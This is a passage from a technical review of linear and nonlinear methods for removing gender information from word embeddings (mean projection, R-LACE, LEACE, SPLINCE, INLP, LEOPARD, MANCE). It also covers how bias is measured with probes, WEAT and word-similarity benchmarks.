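Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a variant that replaces the mean with the Tukey median, a version of the median for many dimensions. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest number of words on either side of any flat boundary through it, counting words on the boundary. A point at the edge of a cloud has a depth near zero, and the Tukey median is a point of greatest depth. Tukey-median projection removes the difference between the two groups' medians. In the example with outliers, the outliers would hardly move the female median, so the projection would remove almost the right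 direction.

After the variant's projection, every linear classifier makes at least as many errors as the smaller of the two medians' depths. The projection moves both medians to the same point. Sliding any linear classifier's boundary to this point, without turning it, leaves each group with at least as many words on the wrong side as the depth of its median. Sliding the boundary back can correct the errors in one group but not in both, so at least one group's errors remain.

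In 300 dimensions this guarantee is very weak. A group of n words in d dimensions always has a point of depth at least n/(d + 1), or 25 for 7,500 words. A classifier that makes 25 errors on 15,000 words is still 99.8% accurate. Haghighatkhah and colleagues show that the guarantee can't be improved much in the worst case, because for some arrangements of points no single projection forces more than about n/d errors. Even if each median split its group in half in every direction, only a quarter of all the words would be guaranteed to end up on the wrong side.

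Computing the Tukey median exactly also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. Fast approximations may have a depth of only about n/d², which is less than one word here. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore recommend mean projection in practice, and used only that method in their experiments.

### R-LACE

R-LACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, treats the choice of direction as a game between a classifier and a projection. Both affect the same quantity,

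Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, θ·Pxᵢ),

which is the classifier's total loss on the projected vectors. One player sets the weights θ to make it small. The other sets P to make it large, but P has to be an orthogonal projection that deletes exactly k dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues advise using the smallest k that maximises the loss, because every further dimension risks damaging the vectors.

With squared error, the solution of the game is Xᵀy, as derived above. For logistic regression, the usual linear classifier that outputs probabilities, they found no formula and had to search numerically. Projection matrices are awkward to search over because a mixture of two is generally not a projection, so R-LACE also allows mixtures. Every eigenvalue of a projection matrix is 0 (a deleted direction) or 1 (a kept one). The relaxed version also allows values in between, as long as their sum stays fixed.

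The program then alternates between small steps that adjust θ to lower the loss, adjust P to raise it, and move P back to the nearest permitted matrix by shifting all its eigenvalues by the same amount and clipping them to between 0 and 1. At the end, it rounds P to a proper projection by deleting the k directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

This isn't guaranteed to converge, and Ravfogel and colleagues report that the loss didn't converge smoothly. The loss is convex in P as well as in θ, so maximizing it over P remains hard after the relaxation. They describe the relaxed game as convex for one player and concave for the other, which would make it well behaved, but that seems to be wrong. They froze P at intervals, trained a new classifier to convergence, and stopped once its accuracy fell to that of always guessing the most common class. They say this worked in every case they tried.

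The theorem in *LEACE*, published a year later, shows that for two equal groups and k = 1, R-LACE's search should find m, the same direction that mean projection removes. No projection can raise the best classifier's loss above that of a constant answer, and only the projection that removes m raises it that far. Mean projection computes m directly by subtracting one group's average from the other's. Any difference between the two methods' directions comes from R-LACE's search, which stops when accuracy looks random and may not have reached the exact optimum.

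### LEACE

Mean projection is the only orthogonal projection that equalises the averages by removing a single direction, but other linear edits also equalise them. Of these, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the vectors least.

To hide gender, an edit can subtract some multiple of m from each word:

x' = x − (r·(x − x̄)) m,

where x̄ is the average word and r is a vector that determines how much to subtract. The averages become equal if r·m = 1. Among all the vectors r that meet this condition, the best is the one for which the amounts subtracted are smallest on average, which means the one for which r·x varies least. That is the least-squares classifier's weight vector θ, rescaled:

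x' = x − [θ·(x − x̄) / (θ·m)] m.

So the edit measures each word's component along the classifier direction and subtracts a multiple of the mean difference. Mean projection uses m for both steps, and a round of INLP uses the classifier direction for both. The paper's proof also covers linear edits that move words in other directions, and it shows that the same edit is optimal however one weights the dimensions when measuring the change.

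In the example, the classifier's reading is x₁ − 0.8x₂. Subtracting it from the first coordinate turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.8x₂, x₂), so LEACE replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second, rather than with zero. The mean squared change is the variance of the reading, which is 1.36, with 1 from the gap between the groups and 0.36 from the leftover noise. Mean projection sets the first coordinate to zero, so its mean squared change is 2, with 1 from the gap and 1 from the noise.

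| Edit | What (x₁, x₂) becomes | Best linear accuracy | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 95% | 0 |
| One round of INLP | (0.39x₁ + 0.49x₂, 0.49x₁ + 0.61x₂) | 68% | 0.83 |
| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | 50% | 3.00 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 50% | 2.00 |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 50% | 1.36 |

The paper presents the same calculation in three steps. It first whitens the vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions without correlations. XᵀX is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so the direction that best predicts gender is also the direction to remove. The second step removes it with an ordinary projection, and the third undoes the whitening, which gives the formula above.

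An edit that uses each word's label achieves a still smaller mean squared change. It shifts each group by a constant so that the averages coincide. In the example, this moves every word by 1, so the mean squared change is 1. *LEACE* calls this the oracle version. It is of little use for a whole vocabulary, because most words have no label.

LEACE can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. For example, it can turn (0, 1) into (0.8, 1), which is 28% longer. When the method's developers edited every layer of a language model in turn, vectors in some models grew so much that the computation produced invalid numbers. They fixed this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection. A word table needs only one edit, so the growth can't build up. A more relevant problem for word tables is that LEACE needs the covariances among all 300 dimensions, which are hard to estimate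 from a short seed list, whereas mean projection needs only the averages.

LEACE changes the vectors less than mean projection does, but both keep the same information. Both edits move a word only along m, so applying mean projection to LEACE's output gives exactly the vectors that mean projection produces from the originals, and vice versa. A new linear classifier trained without a penalty on large weights can therefore make the same predictions from either set. The two sets do differ in their distances and cosines, which word-similarity tests measure.

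### SPLINCE

LEACE keeps the total change small, but it may still change information that matters to the user. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) address this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their method, SPLINCE, achieves linear guarding and also leaves the covariance between the vectors and a chosen target label unchanged. Of all the edits that do both, SPLINCE distorts the vectors least.

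If c is the vector of covariances between the coordinates and the target, an edit with matrix P changes it to Pc, so SPLINCE requires Pm = 0 and Pc = c. Suppose the target in the two-coordinate example has the same covariance with both coordinates, so c points along (1, 1). Mean projection would turn (1, 1) into (0, 1), and LEACE would turn it into (0.8, 1). The only matrix that meets both conditions turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂). Its mean squared change is 1.40, slightly more than LEACE's 1.36.

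The mean squared change rises steeply when the target is closely tied to gender. If c points along (1, 0.1), the same two conditions turn (x₁, x₂) into (10x₂, x₂), and the mean squared change is 86. The edit can restore the target's covariance only from the small part that doesn't lie along m, so it stretches that part tenfold. If c is parallel to m, no solution exists.

SPLINCE requires users to know in advance which information to protect and to have labels for it. That is reasonable for a system built for one task. Holstege and colleagues tested it on Bias in Bios, where the task is to predict people's professions from short biographies. A published table of word vectors has many uses, and nobody can label everything its users may want from it. When there are two groups, SPLINCE also deletes the same direction as LEACE and mean projection, so it has no advantage over them for a linear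 classifier retrained after the edit without a penalty on its weights. It can help if the classifier stays fixed after the edit or is trained with a penalty on large weights.

### Features that go along with gender

In the two-coordinate example, the classifier gained accuracy by using a coordinate that had nothing to do with gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when there is no accuracy to gain. Their proof assumes the easiest case for the classifier, in which some coordinates carry only gender and separate the two groups perfectly on their own, and the rest carry only other information. Suppose a classifier uses only the gender coordinates. If the other coordinates happen to separate the words closest to its boundary too, a widest-margin classifier will always give those coordinates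 some weight, because tilting the boundary widens the margin.

An example with four invented words shows the effect. The first coordinate is gender and the second is topic, positive for care and negative for machinery. The female-labelled words are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the male-labelled words are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), so topic averages zero in both groups. A boundary that uses gender alone separates the groups, with the nearest words at a distance of 1. A boundary perpendicular to (1, 1) also separates them, with the nearest words 1.41 away. An SVM maximizes that distance, so it learns the second boundary, which gives topic as much weight as gender.

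Projecting out (1, 1) then damages the topic coordinate. The female-labelled words end up with topic values of 0 and −2, and the male-labelled words with 0 and 2. Topic was unrelated to gender before the projection, but the two groups' average topic values now differ by 2. A fixed classifier that used only topic would now treat the groups differently. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds can't undo this mixing, and that with enough rounds INLP can shrink every vector to zero.

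They also trained classifiers that didn't use the unwanted attribute, so applying INLP to remove it should have changed nothing. In one experiment, the classifier detected number words from the sum of a sentence's GloVe word vectors, and the attribute to remove was sentence length. Task accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and it fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. Stopping early didn't reliably help. With a fairly strong correlation, accuracy began to drop around the seventh round of INLP, and by then changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP was applied.

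These experiments kept the task classifier fixed, so part of the drop may come from changes in its input vectors rather than from lost information. The theory is also about worst cases. In an online discussion that cites the paper, Ravfogel accepted that such constructions exist but said the methods are "effective in practice".

Mean projection avoids the damage in the four-word example. The averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so it removes the gender coordinate and leaves topic alone. This works only because topic is balanced. If three quarters of the female-labelled words were at (1, 1) and three quarters of the male-labelled words were at (−1, −1), the mean difference would point along (3, 1), tilted 18 degrees towards topic. The SVM's direction would stay at 45 degrees, since it depends only on the words nearest the boundary. LEACE and R-LACE target the same mean difference, so they would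 also remove a mixture of gender and topic.

If care words really are labelled female more often, topic predicts the label, so any method that aims at linear guarding must alter topic information too. Kumar and colleagues use a different standard, under which a good edit removes only features that would change if the attribute itself changed. For a sentence, one can often check this by rewriting it about a man instead of a woman. The word *nurse* can't be rewritten this way, and when the labels come from the direction between *he* and *she*, nothing in the data separates gender from the topics that go with it.

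Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, try to measure the overlap between concepts before the final erasure. They erase one concept with LEACE and record how much harder it becomes to predict another. This interference is 0.5 if a classifier's advantage over a constant answer falls by half. They then train a transformation to reduce the interference between the unwanted concept and the task before applying an existing erasure method. On neural network representations, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group by about 22 points on average, with a similar amount of the unwanted concept left over. Like SPLINCE, the method requires the user to specify which other concepts matter.

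## Tests of whether gender has been removed

After a projection removes a direction, every edited vector has a component of zero along it, so measuring that component again only confirms that the subtraction worked. To find out whether gender is gone, researchers have to look for it in other directions, and they found a lot of it when they first looked.

### What hard debiasing left behind

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two embeddings that supposedly had little gender bias. The first was the Google News embedding after hard debiasing. The second was a version of GloVe that Zhao and colleagues trained in 2018 to store most gender information in the last coordinate of each vector, so that users could drop it. Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother* and *queen*, which left 26,189 words for Google News and 47,698 for GloVe.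 They recorded whether each word leaned male or female along the *he* minus *she* direction in the original embedding, then checked whether they could recover this from the debiased vectors.

In one test, the k-means algorithm sorted the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters without using any labels. After hard debiasing, the clusters matched the original lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before. For the modified GloVe the match was 85.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary GloVe.

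A support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, was trained to predict which gender a word leans toward. It was trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly leaning words and tested on the other 4,000. It classified 88.9% of the test words correctly after hard debiasing, compared with 98.3% before, and 96.5% with the modified GloVe, compared with 98.7% with ordinary GloVe.

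This classifier is nonlinear, so its success doesn't show that a linear one would succeed too, but the clustering result does. K-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat. A linear classifier with the same boundary would also classify 92.5% of the 1,000 words correctly.

Gonen and Goldberg explain the result by noting that most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were. Even if two words are strongly associated with the same gender, each with a cosine of 0.2 with the gender direction, a single projection lowers a cosine of 0.5 between them only to 0.48. *Nurse* is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, and words that used to share a gender association still cluster together.

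They argue that the similarity between gender-stereotyped words matters more in practice than their closeness to *he* or *she*. A program that screens résumés could learn from biased hiring data to prefer some stereotypically male words, then extend the preference to others because their vectors are similar, and hard debiasing would do little to prevent this.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

INLP was published in 2020, and Gonen and Goldberg were among its developers. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of it to GloVe vectors and repeated the 2019 experiments. The accuracy of a linear probe fell from 100% to 49.3%. With 4,500 test words, sampling error alone is about 0.7 percentage points, so 49.3% is consistent with 50%.

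After a single mean projection, Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured an accuracy of 50.6% in predicting gender, a level that INLP took 14 rounds to reach. When they added neutral words as a third class, two projections lowered accuracy to about 34%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. R-LACE also needed to remove only one dimension. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, accuracy was close to 50% for every number of removed dimensions from 1 to 20.

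These results are compatible with the claim in *Null It Out* that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. Many directions can each predict gender to some extent even if deleting one of them is enough to stop linear classifiers from predicting it, because that deletion only has to make the two group averages equal. The R-LACE paper overstates its result when it describes the one-dimensional projection as removing gender "exhaustively", since its own nonlinear probes still predicted gender easily.

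All three methods leave a lot of gender information that a nonlinear classifier can recover. Neural networks with one hidden layer predicted the gender labels with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, 81.6% after mean projection and more than 90% after R-LACE. These figures probably don't show which method removes the most gender information. Mean projection and R-LACE should delete nearly the same direction, so the gap between their results is more likely due to differences in the networks and their training data than to the edits.

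The RBF classifier that Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance after 35 rounds of INLP, but scored above 90% after R-LACE. INLP deletes many more dimensions, which may explain part of the difference. However, a small network still reached 85.0% on the same INLP vectors. The RBF classifier can miss a pattern that another probe finds if its width setting, which determines how close two words must be to count as similar, is poorly chosen. So one nonlinear probe's failure to detect gender is weak evidence that gender is gone.

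Gender can remain predictable after the projection even when both groups have the same average. Suppose that two coordinates remain and that each averages zero in both groups. Their correlation is 0.9 among female-labelled words, so their signs usually match, and −0.9 among male-labelled words, so their signs usually differ. Neither coordinate predicts gender on its own, and a linear classifier trained in the usual way gives the same answer for every word. But a program that checks whether the signs match gets 86% of words right if the coordinates are normally distributed. A small neural network can learn this check.

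These methods protect only against linear classifiers, as their developers acknowledge. This is a serious limit for anyone who publishes word vectors, because most people who download them will feed them into a neural network.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) doesn't train a classifier. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in 2017 to measure whether, for example, science words are closer to male names and arts words closer to female names. For a word w, a set A of male names and a set B of female names, the association is

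s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B.

The test subtracts the average of s over the arts words from its average over the science words, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of s over all these words. The result, d, lies between −2 and 2, and zero means the two averages are equal. The p-value is the share of random regroupings of the words that score at least as high as the real grouping.

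Gonen and Goldberg ran three such tests: career against family words, mathematics against arts, and science against arts. They used first names such as *Amy* and *John* instead of *girl* and *brother*, because hard debiasing deals directly with explicitly gendered words. After hard debiasing, all three associations were still statistically significant, though science against arts was only just so (p = 0.047). In the modified GloVe, the p-values were 0.00008, 0.0003 and 0.006. Sixteen words can be split into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways, and the p-value for career against family is 1/12,870, so no other grouping scored as high as the real one.

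Ravfogel and colleagues used the same kinds of word lists to compare methods that each delete one direction from GloVe. In the row for pair differences, the deleted direction is the first principal component of the differences between ten gendered word pairs.

| Direction removed | Mathematics and arts: d (p) | Career and family: d (p) | Science and arts: d (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 (0.000) | 1.69 (0.000) | 1.63 (0.000) |
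| Pair differences | 1.56 (0.000) | 1.69 (0.000) | 1.63 (0.000) |
| One round of INLP | 1.10 (0.016) | 1.15 (0.007) | 1.03 (0.022) |
| R-LACE | 0.80 (0.062) | 0.78 (0.072) | 0.77 (0.073) |

R-LACE does best, with p-values just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but about half of each association remains. A standardised difference of 0.8 is large by the usual convention, but with only eight words in a group, the test can easily miss an effect of that size.

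It helps to rewrite the score. If all vectors have length 1, cosines are dot products, and the score before dividing by the standard deviation equals

T·N,

where T is the average science vector minus the average arts vector, and N is the average male name minus the average female name. Linear guarding equalises the averages of thousands of labelled words, but N is the difference between two small sets of names, and nothing forces it to be zero or perpendicular to T. This is how a strong association can survive in vectors that defeat every linear probe.

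Projecting out a unit vector u changes the score from T·N to T·N − (T·u)(N·u), ignoring the small effect of rescaling. The subtracted product can be positive or negative, so deleting another direction sometimes strengthens the association.

After 35 rounds of INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues found no significant association in any of the three tests (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761). Haghighatkhah and colleagues tracked the scores round by round and found that they fell within two to four rounds to about the level that mean projection reaches in one step, rose again, then dropped sharply between rounds 20 and 25. A linear probe had been at chance long before that drop. The science score went from 0.467 to −0.310, so science words ended up closer to female names than arts words were. The p-values alone do not show this reversal. Random projections after mean projection lower the scores in a similar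 way on average, so the late drop is poor evidence that INLP was still removing gender.

### Do hand-picked directions make a difference?

In the table, deleting the first principal component of the pair differences hardly changed any association. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* reports that deleting up to ten such components had no significant effect on a linear probe either. But *Null It Out* reports that deleting ten hand-picked directions lowered the probe's accuracy from 100% to 80.7%, even though both papers list the same ten word pairs.

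With ten directions, the two projections should give identical results. Ten difference vectors span at most ten dimensions, and their ten principal components span the same space.

A possible explanation is centring. Standard software for principal component analysis subtracts the average from the data before it looks for directions. If each row of data is a difference such as *he* minus *she*, that average is the part of the gender difference that all the pairs share. Write each pair's difference as

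dᵢ = d̄ + eᵢ,

where d̄ is the average and eᵢ is the pair's deviation from it. Centring discards d̄, so the components describe only how the pairs disagree with one another. Deleting all the deviations would leave every pair with the same remaining difference, namely whatever part of d̄ lies outside the space of the deviations. The shared gender direction would be almost untouched. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this by subtracting each pair's own mean from its two words, which keeps the shared difference.

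The R-LACE paper doesn't make clear which version it used, so this is a guess, but it would also explain the association scores. Dev and Phillips found that the direction from word pairs and the direction from first names are only 36 degrees apart, so removing the first should noticeably lower the score on a test that uses first names. The score fell only from 1.57 to 1.56, which suggests that the projection removed something else. Running both versions on the same vectors would show whether the guess is right. Until someone does that, I would give more weight to the 80.7%.

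Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, studied the same kind of projection in GloVe, word2vec and FastText (which also uses the character sequences inside words). They removed principal components of the pair differences one after another and tracked direct bias and WEAT scores. Direct bias is the average size of the projections of a list of gender-neutral words onto a gender direction g. It fell almost to zero in all three embeddings after the first component was removed, and removing more made little difference. WEAT scores fell more slowly, sometimes rose, and behaved differently in each embedding. Removing any single component on its own had little effect on WEAT. Each additional component removed also disturbed the words' neighbourhoods more.

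They conclude that direct bias lies mostly in one direction and that the associations are spread over many. The claim about direct bias is close to true by definition, because deleting g makes direct bias exactly zero if g is the first principal component, and nearly zero if g is another estimate of the same direction.

The WEAT result is more informative, but it may have the same problem with centring. The paper assumes that the differences between paired words average to zero, which isn't true of real pairs because *he* minus *she* and *man* minus *woman* point roughly the same way. If the program enforced this assumption by subtracting the average, the first component would miss the shared gender direction, and removing that component should barely change the WEAT scores. Mean projection lowered the three WEAT scores by about two thirds to three quarters with a single direction, so these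 associations are concentrated enough for one well-chosen direction to remove most of them.

### Bias by neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg also proposed a measure based on nearest neighbours. For each profession, they counted how many of the 100 closest words leaned male in the original embedding, then correlated these counts with the professions' own original lean. Hard debiasing lowered the correlation from 0.747 to 0.606. In the modified GloVe the correlation was 0.792, against 0.820 for ordinary GloVe.

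INLP did little better. Ravfogel and colleagues report that it lowered the correlation from 0.852 to 0.734, and they acknowledge that much of this bias remains. Haghighatkhah and colleagues give the same figures as percentages, report 74.5% for mean projection, and say that unbiased vectors would score about 50%. This seems to be a misreading, because the original figures are correlations, for which zero means no association. Both methods are therefore much further from the goal than a 50% target suggests.

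The measure takes both the profession's lean and its neighbours' leans from the original vectors, so an edit can affect the result only by changing which words are neighbours. If a projection removed gender but left every neighbourhood as it was, the correlation would stay the same. *Null It Out* gives the example of *chemist*, which may still count as male after the projection because it is close to other scientific professions that used to lean male. Those words are close to *chemist* because they are about science, and a good embedding should keep them there. A high score therefore shows that a program could still infer the old stereotype from a word's neighbours, but reducing the score to zero would probably damage the meaning of many words.

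### Labels that come from the embedding

The probes, the clustering and the neighbour measure all use labels derived from *he* minus *she*, or from a similar direction, so the tests are partly circular. A linear classifier will always score 100% on these labels before the edit, and that score is therefore not evidence about stereotypes.

In real word vectors, information about the *he* minus *she* direction is also present in other directions, so a classifier still reaches 80.7% accuracy after ten hand-picked directions are removed. If every coordinate were instead drawn independently from the same normal distribution, labels based on *he* minus *she* would be perfectly predictable before the edit, but deleting that one direction would reduce any classifier to guessing, because the other directions would hold no information about it.

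This information may not always be about gender. The 500 most female-leaning words in Gonen and Goldberg's first vocabulary start with *petite*, *mums* and *bra* but include *watchdogs* and *watercolors* near the bottom. The male list starts with *rookie* and *burly* and ends with words few people would call gendered, such as *playable*, *grinning* and *impersonation*. The INLP experiments used 7,500 words on each side, and many of them probably have an even weaker connection to gender. A probe can score well on such lists by recognising words about sport or clothing.

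Ravfogel and colleagues respond in the R-LACE paper that the direction only supplies approximate labels, and that they also measure bias in several other ways. WEAT supports this defence best, because its word lists don't depend on the embedding. The other measures reuse the labels. Training a probe to predict crowd workers' ratings of occupations, collected in the 2016 work, from the edited vectors would give an independent check, but none of the probe experiments described here used those ratings.

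If a linear probe scores at chance, linear classifiers can no longer identify which labelled words used to lean towards *he*, but they might still be able to predict what people regard as male or female.

### Removing what nonlinear probes find

One approach to removing nonlinear information is to apply the projection to a larger set of features. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) does this with kernels, functions that compute the dot product two vectors would have after being expanded into more features. For vectors with two coordinates, the kernel (x·y + 1)² corresponds to six features: a constant, the two coordinates, their squares and their product. In the example above, the product of the coordinates is positive when their signs agree, so it predicts gender well. In the expanded space, a linear classifier can use this product and a projection can remove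 it.

The method runs R-LACE's game between a classifier and a projection in a 1,024-feature approximation of this space and removes one direction. A neural network is then trained to convert the result back into an ordinary word vector.

Removing gender with a kernel method works against a probe with the same kernel and settings, at least for some kernels. The probe's average accuracy fell from above 99% to 59% for polynomial kernels and to 69% for RBF kernels. But a polynomial probe with different settings still reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the edit used. The WEAT score for science and arts fell from 1.56 to about 0.74, and a linear kernel did as well as any other. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that removing all nonlinear information is still an open problem.

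Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, got much further with LEOPARD, which tries to make the whole distributions of the groups match, beyond their averages. It measures the gap between two groups as

average k(f, f') + average k(m, m') − 2 · average k(f, m),

where f and f' are different female-labelled words, m and m' are different male-labelled words, and k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²) is close to 1 for words that are close together. With the true averages over two distributions, this gap is zero only if the distributions are identical. The program searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the gap as small as possible, using a sum of five kernels with different widths so that it notices differences at several scales. The best version applies LEACE first, because matching distributions in this way doesn't reliably equalise the averages.

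On GloVe, LEOPARD reduced a neural network's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 51.8%. With neutral words included as a third category, accuracy was 36.3%, slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Unlike the kernel method, LEOPARD remained effective against a type of classifier that it hadn't used in training. Two earlier methods that edit the vectors with neural networks, FaRM and KRaM, did about as well as LEOPARD on the male-female test (52.7% and 53.7%).

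LEOPARD's edit is a linear projection, so a linear projection can remove nonlinear information if it deletes enough dimensions. This version keeps only 150 of the 300 dimensions, whereas mean projection keeps 299, and agreement with human similarity ratings also declines. The labels again come from a gender direction, so the same doubts about what they represent apply.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to limit such damage by editing each vector separately. Their program trains a neural network to predict the unwanted attribute and finds the direction in which a small change to a vector would affect the prediction most. It keeps only the part of this direction along which the vector's nearest unedited neighbours also vary, and moves the vector a short distance along it. It repeats this many times, training a new network every eight rounds. This is meant to keep the edited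 vector in the region where natural vectors lie, so that its other information survives.

The strongest variant applies LEACE, then deletes two directions in which the groups differ most in variance. This deletion targets differences like the one in the two-coordinate example, where the groups have equal averages but opposite correlations. Avitan and colleagues report better nonlinear erasure than earlier methods, with the same loss of other information. Their 119 test settings cover language models and image representations but no fixed word vectors, so LEOPARD provides more direct evidence for word embeddings.

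## Agreement with human similarity ratings

Researchers usually check whether a projection has damaged word meaning by comparing the cosines between word vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. After 35 rounds of INLP, agreement with those ratings rose sharply, although it would be expected to fall a little because every projection deletes information. Most of the rise seems to have little to do with gender.

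### Three lists of rated word pairs

The oldest of the lists, WordSim-353, dates from the early 2000s. *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002) reports that 13 people rated 153 of its pairs and 16 rated the other 200, on a scale from 0 (totally unrelated) to 10 (very much related or identical). Each pair's score is the average of its ratings. The list has only 352 different pairs because the pair *money* and *cash* appears twice, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R.

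The raters' instructions were ambiguous. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2015) point out in *SimLex-999* that raters had to give a "similarity score" on a scale defined in terms of relatedness, and to treat antonyms as similar. As a result, *coffee* and *cup* are rated 6.81, higher than *car* and *train*. A car and a train both have wheels and carry passengers, whereas coffee and a cup have almost nothing in common except that people use them together, a relation psychologists call association.

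Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 to measure similarity alone. They asked 500 native English speakers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to rate how similar the words in each pair were, ignoring association. The 999 pairs include nouns, verbs and adjectives, both concrete and abstract. *Coast* and *shore* score about 9 on both SimLex and WordSim, but *clothes* and *closet* score 8.00 on WordSim and only 1.96 on SimLex. Embeddings usually do much worse on SimLex than on WordSim, because words that occur together tend to get similar vectors even if they mean quite different things.

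In 2009, Agirre and colleagues split WordSim into a similarity part with 203 pairs and a relatedness part with 252. Both include the same hundred or so unrelated pairs, so scores on the two parts aren't independent. The similarity part adds pairs that three annotators judged similar, and the relatedness part adds pairs that they judged associated but not similar. The similarity part therefore leaves out pairs like *coffee* and *cup*, and Hill and colleagues warn that an embedding can do well on it without separating similarity from association.

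MTurk-771 has 771 pairs with ratings of relatedness. It comes from Halawi, Dror and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Learning of Word Relatedness with Constraints* (2012).

### From cosines to a score

To score an embedding, a program computes the cosine for each pair of words. It then ranks the pairs twice, by cosine and by human rating, and compares the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, this is

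ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of pair i. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The ratings in the example below come from *WordSim353*, an online copy of the list. The cosines are invented.

| Pair | Human rating (rank) | Cosine before (rank) | Cosine after (rank) |
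|---|---|---|---|
| *dollar*, *buck* | 8.56 (1) | 0.41 (3) | 0.44 (2) |
| *dollar*, *yen* | 6.31 (2) | 0.62 (1) | 0.60 (1) |
| *dollar*, *profit* | 5.38 (3) | 0.45 (2) | 0.40 (3) |
| *dollar*, *loss* | 2.19 (4) | 0.38 (4) | 0.36 (4) |
| *drink*, *car* | 0.31 (5) | 0.20 (5) | 0.15 (5) |

Before the edit, the rank differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. After the edit, *buck* and *profit* swap places in the ranking. The squares then add up to 2, so ρ = 0.9. No cosine changes by more than 0.05.

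Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every cosine would leave it unchanged. Pearson's correlation, which some papers report instead, uses the values themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. In the example, it rises from 0.69 to 0.78. A Pearson score from one paper cannot be compared with a Spearman score from another, even for the same vectors and word pairs.

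### The gain after 35 rounds

Ravfogel and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between human similarity ratings and GloVe vector similarities before and after 35 rounds of INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues added results for a single mean projection.

| List | Original | Mean projection | 35 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| WordSim, similarity | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.799 |
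| WordSim, relatedness | 0.599 | 0.589 | 0.698 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.728 |

(A summary table in the mean projection paper gives 0.373 for SimLex after the edit. This is the score of the original vectors, so it is probably a copying error, and the text and the detailed table both give 0.385.)

Mean projection and R-LACE hardly changed the scores. Removing one direction with R-LACE lowered the Pearson correlation with SimLex from 0.399 to 0.392, compared with 0.395 after one round of INLP. Small changes are expected because a single projection hardly changes most cosine similarities.

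The large gains after 35 rounds surprised Ravfogel and colleagues. They suggested that many words have a considerable gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity, so that removing it brings the words' cosine similarities closer to the ratings. They left this for others to test.

The mean projection results count against the idea that gender was distorting the cosines. One projection reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy, but the SimLex score rose by only 0.012 and both WordSim scores fell slightly. If gender did distort the cosines, it must have done so through information that linear classifiers can't use.

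The gain also seems to come too late to be an effect of removing gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues computed the SimLex score after every round and found that it rose mainly between rounds 8 and 14, with little change before or after. By round 6, a linear classifier's accuracy on the three classes had already fallen to 39.9%, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that most of the gain came after the gender information was gone. But in their test with only the two gendered classes, accuracy didn't reach chance until round 14, so INLP may still have been removing some gender information while the score was rising. Because the timing is inconclusive, they also ran a control experiment.

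### Random projections as a control

The control replaces some or all of INLP's rounds with projections along random directions. If the SimLex score rises just as much, the gain doesn't depend on removing gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tried three versions of 35 steps each and ran each one 500 times with new random directions.

| Edit | Average SimLex score | 95% interval | Share of INLP's gain |
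|---|---|---|---|
| 35 random projections | 0.447 | 0.43 to 0.46 | 64% |
| Mean projection, then 34 random | 0.478 | 0.46 to 0.50 | 91% |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random | 0.486 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 97% |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 | one run | 100% |

INLP's score of 0.489 falls within the intervals for both mixed versions. Replacing its last 27 rounds with random projections made almost no difference to the SimLex score, so the effect of those rounds didn't depend on gender labels. Haghighatkhah and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from reducing the number of dimensions, not from removing gender.

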